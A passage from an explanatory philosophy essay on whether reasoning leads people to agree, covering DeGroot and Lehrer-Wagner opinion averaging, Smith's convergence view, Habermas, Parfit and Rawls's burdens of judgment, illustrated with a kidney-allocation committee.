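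Let W be the weight matrix and p the column of opening numbers. The numbers are Wp after one round and Wᵏp after *k* rounds. Each entry in Wᵏ is the share that one person's opening opinion has in another person's opinion after *k* rounds.

### When the group agrees

With more people, agreement depends on who respects whom. The condition in Bradley's *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (2007) is roughly that somebody gives her own judgement some weight and everyone else respects her, directly or through a chain of other people. If Omar gives Ines no weight but gives some to a nurse who respects Ines, Ines's opinion still reaches him in the second round. DeGroot's own condition, which *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) restates, is that after some number of rounds k, at least one column of Wᵏ contains no zeros, meaning that somebody's opening opinion has had some influence on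 everyone.

This is enough because repeated averaging shrinks the range of opinions toward zero. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody can move beyond the group's highest or lowest opinion. Suppose that after two rounds at least a tenth of everyone's opinion comes from Ines's opening number. They all share that tenth and can differ only in the rest, so the range of opinions is at most nine tenths of what it was. After two more rounds it is at most nine tenths of that, and so on. The argument holds for any opening opinions. If Ines started at ten and Omar at zero, they would still agree, though on 5.71.

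The requirement that somebody trust herself rules out the unusual case in which Ines gives all her weight to Omar and he gives all of his to her. They would swap numbers in every round and never agree.

Lehrer and Wagner go further than DeGroot by requiring a "chain of positive respect" from each member to every other, so that everyone has some influence on the result (Martini 2011, *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*). The difference matters when respect goes only one way. If Ines gives Omar no weight and he gives her 0.4, she stays at 8 while he moves to 5, then 6.2, then 6.92, and eventually to 8. DeGroot's condition holds and they agree, but only because Omar has adopted Ines's position. If neither gives the other any weight, they stay at 8 and 3.

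Less extreme weights have a similar but milder effect. If Ines gave Omar 0.1 rather than 0.3, they would settle on exactly seven. So a member gets more of her own way by respecting the others less, whether or not she is a better judge. A member can also gain influence by misreporting her opinion. If Omar really thought three but opened with zero, then followed the procedure with the original weights, they would settle on about 4.57, which is closer to what he wanted. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, studied a campaigner who declares whatever opinion will best steer the others. They found the best strategy extremely hard to compute even for a very small group and a campaign of ten rounds. The model's ordinary members, however, always report their real opinions and assume that others do too.

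### Factions

A large group can divide into factions that ignore each other. Martini gives a matrix for four people in which the first two give weight only to themselves and each other, and so do the last two. Suppose the first pair start at ten and five, and the second pair at nine and two. With Martini's weights, the first pair settle on seven and the second on three, and they stay there, so the four never all agree. Members of a faction need not start with similar views, since here the person at nine is paired with the person at two.

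Now suppose one member of the first faction begins to give a hundredth of her weight to someone in the second, and nobody in the second does the same in return. Even this small weight eventually brings both members of the first faction to three, because the second faction keeps influencing them and they never influence it. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes such patterns as networks, with an arrow from each person to those she influences. A *closed* component is a set of people who all influence one another, directly or indirectly, and whom nobody outside it influences. Two closed components can disagree forever. If there is only one, and at least one person in it gives her own judgement some weight, everyone in the network ends up agreeing with it.

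So far the weights have stayed the same from round to round. In *bounded-confidence* models they depend on how far apart the opinions are. Each person gives equal weight to all opinions within a certain distance of her own and ignores the rest. These models fit people who take a very different opinion as a sign of bad judgement, as Ann did with Beth.

Suppose four members of a committee start at three, four, seven and eight kidneys, and each listens only to people no more than two kidneys away. After one round, two of them are at 3.5 and two are at 7.5, and they stay there. Now suppose a fifth member starts at 5.5. She is close enough to the people at four and seven to draw them toward her, and they draw in the people who started at three and eight. After four rounds, all five are at 5.5. She never changes her own number, and nobody has to respect anyone whose opinion is far from their own.

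Hegselmann and colleagues point out that mathematicians only partly understand the behaviour even this simple rule produces, because a small change in one person's opinion can suddenly bring her within someone else's range. In these models, whether mutual respect between neighbours is enough to unite a group depends on whether people with intermediate opinions connect the extremes and continue to do so as everyone's opinions change.

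### Whether it is rational to average

Nobody disputes the theorem, but it only establishes what will happen if Ines keeps averaging and doesn't give her a reason to do so. Lehrer and Wagner argue that refusing to average is inconsistent because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic if one respects them. But this assumes that averaging is the only way to respect someone's opinion. Ines might respect Omar's opinion by checking her own work, becoming less confident, or asking him more questions. She might also decide, on hearing his number, that she had overrated him, and change the weights rather than her opinion.

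Lehrer and Wagner also give a mathematical argument for averaging opinions rather than combining them in other ways. In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983), they consider a group that combines its members' probabilities for several rival hypotheses. They require the group to give a hypothesis a probability of zero if every member does, and to base its probability for each hypothesis only on the members' probabilities for that hypothesis. With three or more hypotheses, only weighted averages satisfy both conditions.

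Shares of ten kidneys have the same mathematical form as probabilities, since none is negative and they add up to a fixed total. But the committee is dividing the kidneys between only two rules, and with two options many other methods satisfy the conditions, such as taking the median in a larger committee. If the committee added a third rule, such as priority for children, the theorem would apply and the median would no longer qualify. Even then, the theorem would not determine how much weight each member's opinion should get, or show that the members should come to *believe* the result.

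#### Equal weight

Elga argues that peers should get equal weight. In *Consensual Decision-Making Among Epistemic Peers*, Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009) connect the model with this *equal weight view*. They give a general definition of when people treat one another as peers, and prove a theorem that supports the view. If Ines and Omar each gave the other a weight of 0.5, they would agree on 5.5 after one round. If each kept 0.7 and gave the other 0.3, they would take longer but still reach 5.5, because both would favour their own opinions to the same degree.

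The argument for the equal weight view resembles Mogensen's point about intuitions. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that my holding an opinion doesn't make it more rational, just as my doing something doesn't make it more permissible. The view is surprisingly hard to state precisely. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that the most obvious ways of doing so conflict with Bayesian principles, the standard rules for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The view may also undermine itself. If Ines accepts it and a peer rejects it, it seems to require her to become less confident in it. Knoks has developed a formal model of such reasoning to answer this objection.

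Giving two opinions equal weight is also different from splitting the difference between them. In Christensen's restaurant case, the two friends should perhaps think $43 and $45 equally likely, but it would be strange for them to agree on $44, which neither calculation supports. The sensible result comes from averaging their probabilities rather than their answers. So Ines needs a reason to think her disagreement with Omar is unlike the one about the bill before she averages eight and three.

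#### Facts and values

Carlo Martini, Jan Sprenger and Mark Colyvan argue that the model does badly when there is a fact to get right, partly because it includes no account of what the weights measure or why combining opinions this way should bring anyone closer to the truth. With the same weights, Ines could take a weighted geometric average, which multiplies powers of the numbers instead of adding multiples of them, and move to about 5.96 in the first round instead of 6.5. She would need to know how people's errors arise to choose between these methods. People's reputations may not help her much either, since research on expert judgement has mostly found no positive relation between people's perceived expertise and how well they perform.

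Repeating the process makes matters worse. Ines gave Omar's opinion a weight of 0.3, presumably because she thought it deserved that much. After the second round, his opening opinion accounts for 0.39 of hers, and in the end for about 0.43. He hasn't told her anything new about kidneys in the meantime, but has only moved toward her opinion in response to what she thought.

Lehrer and Wagner can reply that later rounds draw on a different kind of information. Omar may be a good judge of who is a good judge, and he thinks his own opinion deserves a weight of 0.6. If Ines gives some weight to that assessment, she has a reason to move further. But someone can be good at allocating kidneys and bad at judging colleagues, so there is no reason to use the same weights for both. Later rounds would also require Ines to assess how well people judge judges of judges, and so on without end. Martini, Sprenger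 and Colyvan doubt that anyone can do this, and think such assessments should count for less the further they get from the original question.

Bradley adds that the model does not account for the relations between people's opinions. The same result from two scientists is better evidence if they ran separate experiments than if they ran one together. Ines could allow for this when she chooses her weights, but the model does not show her how. Bradley also describes a case in which no average is right, which we can adapt to a donated kidney. Ines has seen a blood test and knows that the kidney matches the patient. Omar has read the biopsy and knows that it is healthy. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the kidney is both healthy and a match. Once they share what they know, both can be certain that it is, but any average of 30 and 30 is 30. Lehrer and Wagner would say that people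 should share their evidence before they start to average. That is a fair reply, but it means the model does not describe how people learn from each other.

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan think the model does better with preferences, taste and questions of value, as long as no fact makes one answer correct. The weights can then stand for how much each person cares about the others' preferences, or wants to agree with them. Friends choosing a restaurant might give extra weight to a visitor's preferences. Repeating the process also makes sense, because the wish to agree doesn't disappear after one round. If a friend hardly moves from her first choice, the others may learn that she feels strongly about it and give way.

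Martini describes a case with a similar purpose, in which Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls adapted the model to help a group decide how much criteria such as recreation and biodiversity should count in choosing urban open spaces to conserve in California. The researchers derived the weight each member gave to another's opinion from how far apart the two members' opinions were, so nobody had to announce how much they respected anyone else.

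This defence works well for restaurants, because what my friends want to eat is a reason for choosing where to go. It is less convincing for the kidneys. Omar's preference for three doesn't give the patients a better claim to be treated by waiting time, and if Ines moves toward him because she wants to agree with him, that looks more like conformity than persuasion. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan think the procedure is reasonable whether a stubborn friend has strong preferences or simply doesn't care what the others want. That may be true among friends, but on a committee that decides who gets a kidney, the procedure would favour the member who listens least. Anyone who thinks there is a correct way to allocate the kidneys will also count the dispute as factual, so all the earlier objections apply again.

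### Braaten's objection

Jane Braaten objects to the model in defence of Habermas, who thinks people should reach agreement by exchanging arguments. When a discussion gets stuck, the participants can discuss the standards they have been using to judge one another's arguments. Braaten asks whether averaging is meant to replace that discussion. If it is, the procedure leaves out information the group could have used. For example, Omar gives Ines a weight of 0.4, perhaps because she ran the follow-up clinic but has never worked on a dialysis ward. He might change somebody's mind by stating his reasons, which the others can't learn from the weight alone.

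Lehrer and Wagner intend people to average only once further discussion would not change anybody's opinion, a state they call "dialectical equilibrium" in a passage quoted by Hegselmann and colleagues. That answers the charge that they cut the argument short. But Braaten argues against this version too. If the participants have discussed everything, including their standards, and still disagree, that gives them no particular reason to average. They could equally well regard the question as unresolved until they learn more.

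Donated kidneys soon become unusable, so the committee has a reason to choose a number promptly, but the deadline doesn't give it a reason to believe that the number is right. Historians who disagree about the causes of a war have no such deadline and can leave the question open.

### Consensus or compromise

Ines and Omar would both end up at 5.86, but the arithmetic does not show whether respect or power produced the agreement. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, the weights can represent either. If Omar gives Ines a weight of 0.4 because she can have him removed from the committee, every number in the table stays the same.

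Even when the weights represent respect, people may use the average to reach a decision without adopting it as their opinion. Bradley calls this kind of compromise a "derivative" consensus, because the members endorse the method but need not share the judgement it produces. Martini reports that, many years later, Wagner himself came to see the model as an advanced method of combining opinions rather than an account of how people should change their minds.

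Part of the movement could still be genuine persuasion. If Gibbard is right that Omar's judgement is a small reason for Ines to weigh waiting time more heavily, she might sincerely come to think that 6.5 is the right number, and he might come to think the same of 5.0. Each would then have given the other as much weight as they thought the other deserved. Their disagreement would have shrunk from five kidneys to one and a half, but to narrow it further they would need new reasons, or grounds for trusting each other's assessments of who judges well. If they had neither and both voted for six, they would be compromising, but over a smaller disagreement.

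## The view that fully rational people would agree

Averaging can bring Ines and Omar to a single number whether or not the reasons favour it. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that good enough reasoning would lead them to agree without averaging. If Ines and Omar were both fully rational, he thought, they would want the same thing done with the ten kidneys, and so would everybody else. He also held that if this was wrong, nobody has a normative reason to do anything.

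### What counts as fully rational

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out its three conditions. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, and deliberates correctly. Meeting these conditions takes much more than good sense. Someone who leaves a building because of a false fire alarm behaves sensibly, but if she doesn't know the alarm is false, she is not fully rational in Smith's sense.

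Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends, imagining the options properly, and filling in vague aims, such as working out what would make an evening entertaining. Smith adds that the person must not be depressed or apathetic and, above all, must try to fit her desires into a coherent whole. Suppose Ines wants children to go ahead of adults on the kidney list but not on the liver list, and can't name any difference between the lists that matters to her. She then has to give up one of these desires or find a more general one that explains both. Philosophers call the end point of this process *reflective equilibrium*, where a person's general principles and her judgements about cases fit together.

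None of these conditions specifies what a rational person will want. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, notes that Smith could have guaranteed agreement by declaring that a rational person must want less suffering, but then he would have assumed his conclusion. Smith hopes instead that getting the facts right and thinking well will be enough to lead people to want the same things.

On this theory, Ines has reason to do what her fully rational self would advise her to do, which isn't always what that self would do. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines a man who wants only long-term pleasure, and who would get more of it from an apple than from a chocolate. His rational self would simply eat the apple. But if the actual man can resist the chocolate only by causing himself a lot of pain, his rational self may advise him to eat the chocolate.

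### Why reasons might depend on agreement

Smith's first argument for tying reasons to agreement starts from the fact that people argue about reasons. If Omar says that six years of waiting is a reason to favour a patient and Ines denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if each were talking only about what their own rational self would want, both could be right, just as one person can truthfully say "I'm hungry" while another says "I'm not". Smith concludes that they must be talking about what *any* rational person would want.

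Smith also appeals to arbitrariness. If the fully rational Omar favoured long waits only because the actual Omar had grown up fond of queues, then an accident of upbringing would determine what he had reason to do. Smith thinks that a consideration loses its authority when it turns out to rest on such an accident. Lenman (1999) reports in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that Smith feared calling someone malignant would then be no more serious than complaining that he constantly grins.

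For these arguments to work, Smith needs every *possible* rational being to agree, whatever it wanted to begin with. Agreement among everybody alive would not be enough. Suppose they all wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only because they happened to have that desire. If their agreement determined what was right, something else would have been right had they wanted something else.

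### What they would have to agree about

Ines and Omar could agree completely about each other's reasons, accepting that Ines has reason to vote for eight and Omar has reason to vote for three, and still want different things. Sobel explains that Smith expects a stronger kind of agreement, in which both want the same thing for themselves in the same circumstances. Even that would not always prevent conflict, since two patients can each want the next kidney for themselves.

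Whether people agree also depends on how precisely we describe what they want. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may both just want to hear some music. Sobel calls the first agreement thicker than the second. Very thin agreement is easy to find, since perhaps every rational being wants to live a good life, but it resolves few disputes. Ines and Omar already agree that the committee should allocate the kidneys fairly, but they still disagree about how to do so. Unless Smith says how thick the agreement must be, he could respond to any apparent disagreement by describing the desires more vaguely.

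Tastes look like an obvious counterexample, since nobody expects all rational people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith's answer, which resembles Pettit's remark about wine and beer, is to treat a preference for wine as part of the drinker's circumstances. A beer drinker can then agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to visit the wine bar. Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but people do not treat all their preferences that way. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, whereas he opposes cruelty even in an imagined situation where he wants to be cruel. He calls attitudes like his opposition to cruelty *ideals*.

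Omar's view about waiting is an ideal in this sense if he wants long waits to count even in a situation where he has stopped caring about them. So Smith needs rational people to have the same ideals, as well as to agree about which preferences are mere tastes. Some ideals have little to do with morality. A man may want to keep dressing fashionably even if he someday stops caring about it, without thinking that anyone else must. Gibbard calls such ideals *existential*, because they are choices about what kind of person to be, and the people who make them believe that reason doesn't dictate them. On Smith's theory that belief is false, and fully rational people have no false beliefs. They would therefore have no existential ideals, which is a serious drawback of the theory.

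### Reasons without agreement

Sobel also denies that reasons depend on agreement. Even if all reasons come from desires, two people can argue about whether Omar has a reason to vote for three, because they are both talking about Omar. One may be wrong about what Omar would want if he deliberated properly, just as one may be wrong about what red wine does to the body. Sobel concedes that this argument may not work for reasons that apply to all rational people regardless of what they want, and moral reasons may be of that kind. The concession matters because Ines and Omar are arguing about what the committee should do, and facts about Omar's desires would not settle that.

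Lenman explains moral disagreement without expecting rational people to agree. Members of a gallery's board can disagree about whether to buy a Turner or a Pollock, and Smith does not expect reason to settle questions of art. They still disagree, because they are deciding what the gallery should do. Smith reasons that if two people disagree about what is right, at least one of them believes something false, and that a fully rational person would have avoided the mistake. Lenman thinks Smith draws this conclusion too quickly. If it takes very little for a moral claim to be true or false, a claim might be false even though some rational beings have no way to find that out. If it takes a lot, two people might disagree about what to do without either of them saying anything true or false.

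Both critics reject the argument from arbitrariness. A person can have a reason to choose chocolate without having a reason for preferring it. Romeo is not rationally required to love Juliet, but it would be odd if realising this made him care less about her. Lenman suggests that we can distinguish morality from taste by how we feel about losing each. He would not mind if a medicine took away his taste for Coca-Cola, but he would mind very much if it took away his aversion to betraying his friends. He can say so without supposing that every rational being shares that aversion.

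Sobel also imagines someone who deliberates perfectly and then learns that other perfect deliberators want different things. According to Smith's theory, she has no reasons at all, not even a reason to avoid pain, which is very hard to believe. Smith could instead claim that a desire gives someone a reason only if all rational people would share it. The deliberator might then have a reason to avoid pain, but the man with the ideal of dressing well would still have no reason to buy a coat that suits him.

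### Starting from very different desires

Fully rational people might agree even if reasons don't depend on their agreement. Hubin describes a case that favours Smith's view. Two people want their friends to flourish and have no such desire about strangers. They try to make their desires coherent, can find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and come to want everyone to flourish. Learning facts can also change basic desires. A climber who learns that her hobby terrifies her family may lose her desire to climb, even though she never climbed as a means to anything else.

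But the climber changes because she already cares about her family. Lenman asks what would happen to the daleks, the aliens in the television series *Doctor Who*, who are brilliant logicians and want above all to conquer territory and exterminate everyone else. If they knew every fact and made their desires as coherent as possible, it is hard to see why they would stop exterminating people. Smith's claim applies to daleks even though they are fictional, because it covers all possible rational beings. And if all actual humans did come to agree, Hubin thinks the explanation might be their human nature rather than their rationality. They may start with similar desires, or be naturally inclined to reach agreement with one another.

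Either explanation would get Ines and Omar to agree on one number, so they might not care which was correct. But two of Hubin's other points apply to ordinary people. He suggests deliberation could make some of them disagree more. Two people may start with slightly different views about how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn more and make their desires more coherent, one may come to want a radically equal society and the other a free market with very little taxation.

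Hubin also thinks that one person could almost certainly make the same desires coherent in different ways without making a mistake. Suppose Ines wants a young mother to receive a kidney before an older man who has waited slightly longer. She could explain this by a general desire either to save years of life or to help people with dependants. If both fit equally well with everything else she wants, Smith's account of deliberation does not determine which she should adopt. There may then be no fact about what a fully rational Ines would want, even leaving aside whether Omar would want the same thing.

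Lenman also worries that all rational beings might agree with the daleks in favoring extermination. He thinks that if we learned this, we would lose interest in what fully rational beings want. Smith could reply that people sometimes discover unwelcome truths. But few of us would take up extermination on learning that fully rational beings favor it, which suggests that our reason for opposing it now is not that we think they would oppose it.

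### Whether past agreement is evidence

Smith also relied on the fact that some old moral disputes have faded. He cited slavery, the usual example, along with workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and held that moral argument had helped to resolve these disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were gradually discovering moral truths that are far from obvious but knowable by reflection. If so, we can expect today's deadlocks to give way too. He added that some of them persist only because one side reasons badly.

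Sobel replies that many past arguments relied on factual mistakes or poor logic, and that their audiences were often in no position to object. The parties also usually shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, so they may only have discovered through argument that they already agreed. Smith would need a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of good reasons. Smith also accepts Derek Parfit's remark that belief in God held back moral reasoning for most of history. But much past agreement rested on religion, so if Parfit is right, that agreement is little evidence of where secular reasoning leads.

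The causes of agreement can be hard to see from the outside. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, cites an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They at first saw very different movements, but their reports grew more alike when they gave them in front of a group. Hassan thinks they were probably afraid of standing out, and people have even more reason to fear standing out over morality. Rulers have also rewarded agreement. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, and Scandinavian nobles who became Christians gained wealth and political safety. Converts may at first have been conforming, but later generations grew up with the new norms and sincerely believed in them.

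Michael Huemer, who defends moral realism, thinks causes like these cannot explain the overall pattern. Opinion has moved in the same direction on slavery, war, torture and votes for women, and in almost every country. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if each change had a separate, accidental cause. Hassan answers that a single cause could produce the pattern without any moral truths. Shaun Nichols, for example, argues that norms last longer when they fit the emotions most people have, and Friedrich Nietzsche thought the weak promoted equality out of resentment, to protect themselves from the strong.

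Hassan's claim that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats Smith's argument seems too strong. Smith claims to have the *best* explanation, so a rival has to be about as good as his, and Hassan does not try to show that Nietzsche's is. The explanations can also be combined, since enslaved people had both an interest in ending slavery and excellent arguments against it. Still, nobody can tell how much the arguments contributed without studying the history in detail, which Smith did not do. His examples also differ from the kidney dispute, because they are mostly about whose interests count, and Ines and Omar already agree that every patient's do.

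### Smith's second attempt

Smith now accepts that his defence of the convergence requirement failed. He had to explain why all possible rational beings would want the same things, and coherence could not explain this, because very different sets of desires can be equally coherent. In 1994 he answered that people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, and that these beliefs would converge as people argued. But even careful argument can reach a bad conclusion if it starts from bad premises.

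Smith illustrates the problem with two excellent philosophers he calls Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of these two is not ideal. To say which, Smith would have to know what is desirable. But he had defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would all want, so he could not use it to identify them. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he had no way to identify those faults without assuming which conclusions were correct.

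Smith's new argument starts from the nature of agents rather than from anyone's moral opinions. An *agent* is a being that acts on its desires and on its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some kinds of thing have a standard by which their members can be judged. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in feeding off its host. Smith thinks we can rank agents similarly. An ideal agent does what she has reason to do, and does so *robustly*, meaning that she would still have done it if things had been somewhat different. He proposes comparing theories of reasons by how simple they are and by how robustly their ideal agents would succeed.

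He first considers a theory inspired by David Hume, in which an agent's reasons depend on the desires she would have if they were coherent. Even an ideal agent of this sort could easily fail to satisfy them. Her desires may change, so that on Monday she ruins something she will want on Friday. Other people may also get in her way, unless their desires happen to fit with hers, she can dominate them, or she never interacts with them.

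Smith thinks an ideal agent would also have two desires. She would want all agents to be able to find out how to get what they want and to get it, which he calls wanting everyone to be *helped*. She would also want not to *interfere* with anyone using those abilities, unless that person was interfering with others. Anyone who lacked these desires would be open to criticism, and an ideal agent who lost one would use self-control to act as if she still had it. If everyone were like this, each agent could much more reliably do what she had reason to do.

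Smith concludes that all possible ideal agents would agree, but about much less than he used to think. They would all want to help and not to interfere, but otherwise they could live however they liked. He says he was wrong to demand agreement about the rest. This change answers many of Sobel's objections. For example, the man who likes good clothes now has a reason to buy the coat whether or not anyone shares his ideal.

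It is less clear that the argument would work on a dalek. A dalek would be more secure if others did not interfere with it, but it does not follow that it has a reason not to interfere with them. Smith supplies the missing step by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so that the same standard applies to everyone. A dalek that had already conquered the universe could ask why it should accept that supposition. Smith would answer that the dalek succeeded only because it was powerful and would have failed if it were weaker, but the dalek could take this as a reason to become more powerful.

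Other shared desires might also keep agents from interfering with one another. If everyone wanted the greatest total well-being, as Shinger does, they would all be working for the same result. Smith could object that each agent would be less secure, because the others would sacrifice her whenever that increased the total. That may be right, but showing it requires comparing the two conceptions. Smith mainly compares his own conception with the Humean one, and leaves the argument that his is the best of all for another occasion.

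Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to settle the committee's disagreement. Ines and Omar both want to help every patient on the list and not to interfere with anyone, but they already wanted this when they disagreed about eight and three. Smith admits that his argument leaves the content and weight of the reasons to help and not to interfere extremely vague. He suggests that people could make them more precise by agreeing on social rules. Philosophers could also return to seeking reflective equilibrium, but start from these reasons rather than from the moral opinions they feel surest of. He doubts that philosophy would ever remove the need for social rules. If Ines and Omar accepted a rule of six only because the committee needed a rule, they would be compromising.

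### Habermas and the rules of argument

Smith's ideal reasoners could each reach the right answer alone. Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 (Pensky 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*), thought that people have to answer moral questions together. Immanuel Kant had told each person to act only on principles that she could will everyone to follow. Ines could apply that test alone by imagining herself in each patient's position. Habermas thought this would work only if people had much the same interests and outlook, because otherwise she might imagine the patients as too much like herself.

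Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, begins with what people assume when they try to convince one another by argument. They assume that anyone with something relevant to contribute can join the discussion, that everyone has an equal chance to contribute, that people mean what they say, and that nobody is pressured to answer yes or no. Real discussions often fall short of these assumptions, but Habermas thinks that people who argue sincerely cannot avoid making them. One way to identify such assumptions is to look for remarks that undermine themselves, such as "It is raining but I don't believe it." The chair of the committee would make a similar mistake if she said, "I convinced everyone that three was wrong by not letting anyone defend it."

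Habermas uses these assumptions to support two principles. His discourse principle, (D), is that a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion of this kind about what to do. His principle of universalisation, (U), is that a norm is valid if they could all freely and jointly accept what would probably happen to each person's interests and values if everyone followed it. He means this joint acceptance to be a consensus rather than a compromise.

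For matters of fact, he thinks, agreement is only a sign of truth. A kidney may be diseased even if everyone has good grounds for thinking it healthy. But he does not believe in a moral order, independent of people, that norms could match. When everyone concerned could accept a norm for good reasons, their agreement helps to *make* it valid. They cannot make any norm they like valid, because they don't choose the rules of argument, and the norm has to survive every objection they can raise. An actual group can also agree on a norm that isn't valid, for example by overlooking a consideration that somebody raises later.

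A ban on selling places on the waiting list would probably pass this test. Whether eight or three would pass is less clear. Perhaps every patient could accept either rule, knowing that any rule will disappoint someone. In that case (U), as Habermas stated it in 1998, seems to allow both. An earlier version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, also required people to prefer a norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. That version could not allow both rules, and it would allow neither if some patients preferred eight and others three. Habermas separates moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from questions about what makes a life good, on which he expects people in a modern society to remain divided. But how much extra years matter compared with having one's turn may depend partly on what makes a life good, and many critics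 doubt that he can separate the two kinds of question.

The main objection to Habermas is that (U) does not follow from the rules of argument. Those rules require Ines to let Omar speak and to answer what he says, but they do not obviously require her to give his interests the same weight as her own when she decides what to do. If the rules include equal concern for everyone, Habermas has assumed the moral principle he wanted to justify. Otherwise, he has to explain where the principle comes from.

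Habermas replies that the rules give people rights and duties only within an argument, so they are not moral rules and imply nothing about how to treat anyone outside it. He derives (U) by combining them with an idea of what it means to justify a norm. A norm applies to everyone concerned, so anyone who wants to justify it has to convince all of them. He thinks that in a free and equal discussion, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests could do that. This answers the charge of circularity, but it is doubtful that only such reasons would convince everybody. A generous patient, for instance, might freely accept a rule that gave his own interests less weight than other people's.

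According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics and almost none of his followers think his derivation of (U) works. He gradually stopped claiming that (U) follows logically and presented it as a hypothesis supported by his theory of how modern societies developed. Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. Seyla Benhabib thinks he should have admitted that he needed moral premises, such as respect for everyone. With that premise, people who respect one another can still use his account to look for a norm, but it gives those who lack that respect no reason to join the discussion.

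McMahon raises a different problem. If a norm becomes valid only when everyone judges it together, Ines and the others each have nothing to go on until the rest have made up their minds. If each of them can judge it separately, it is unclear why they need to talk, except to learn more about one another. Nor can everyone affected take part. The kidney rule will affect patients who are not yet ill and some who are not yet born, so somebody has to imagine what they would say, much as Kant's solitary reasoner would.

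### Parfit's prediction

According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit held that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and that otherwise there would be no truths about morality. He did not think that agreement makes anything right, or that reasons consist in what rational people would want. Disagreement still worried him, because he thought people recognise moral truths partly by intuition. If people's intuitions still conflicted in idealised conditions, none of them could reasonably trust their own.

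He therefore predicted that they would not. A seminar handout, *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* (2013), sets out his *Convergence Claim*. Parfit claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, shared the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free from anything that would distort their judgement. This is a claim about what people would in fact think, but deciding what counts as a distortion takes normative judgement. If Parfit counted Omar's ten years on a dialysis ward as a distorting influence, he could too easily explain away Omar's disagreement with Ines. The word "similar" also allows some disagreement, perhaps between eight and seven but not between eight and three.

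Nobody has ever been in these conditions, so Parfit had to look for indirect evidence. In 1984 he thought that nobody could yet predict whether we would all agree, "as in Mathematics", but that it was not irrational to have high hopes. According to the review of *On What Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he was much more conscious of disagreement among his fellow philosophers by the time he wrote that book, in which he tried to show that the best versions of their rival theories agree.

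## The view that careful reasoning leaves people divided

The American political philosopher John Rawls found lasting disagreement much less alarming than Parfit did, because he expected it even among people who reason well. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), he calls the causes of such disagreement the *burdens of judgment*.

### The burdens of judgment

Rawls knew that people also disagree because they are selfish, biased or foolish, but he wanted to know what would still divide them without those faults. Kock (2007), in *Norms of Legitimate Dissensus*, quotes his tentative list of causes, which comes to this:

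1. The evidence is often conflicting and complex, and so hard to assess.
2. People who agree about which considerations are relevant may disagree about their weight.
3. Concepts are vague, so people have to use their judgement in hard cases.
4. A person's whole experience of life affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values, and in a modern society people's experiences differ widely.
5. There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides of a question, which makes an overall assessment difficult.
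6. People have to choose among values they cherish, and it is hard to set priorities.

The second burden describes Ines and Omar almost exactly, since they agree that years of life and waiting time both matter but weigh them differently. The fourth may explain why, if he spent ten years on a dialysis ward while she ran the follow-up clinic. The third would arise as soon as they had to define waiting time. A patient might begin to wait when her kidneys fail, when she starts dialysis, or when a doctor puts her on the list, and the committee can't settle which from the word "waiting" alone.

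These burdens cause more disagreement under free institutions. When people can choose their own work, religion and company, their experiences differ more, and when they can speak freely, they defend the different conclusions they reach. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls says that a free culture normally produces a variety of conflicting but reasonable religious and moral outlooks. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he had described a just society whose members all held the same moral doctrine, but he later came to think such a society was impossible. He still hoped that citizens with different outlooks could accept the same basic political principles, but he thought the burdens of judgment would always limit how far they agreed.

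Rawls also thought that reasoning leads to agreement in natural science, at least in the long run. This creates a difficulty for him, because he says the first four burdens are not limited to questions of value. Scientists also have to weigh complex evidence, and they bring different experience to it. If they can overcome these burdens, perhaps Ines and Omar can too. Omar can describe the dialysis ward, and the committee can define waiting time. The last two burdens are specific to values, but they show only that an overall assessment is difficult, and people sometimes solve difficult problems.

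Rawls can reply that he was writing about citizens, who have limited time and only one life's experience each. His view is therefore compatible with Parfit's, which concerns people in idealised conditions. Rawls's view explains well how Omar can be competent and still disagree with Ines, but it doesn't show that they would disagree if they had unlimited time and knew everything relevant.

### Agreement in science and in ethics

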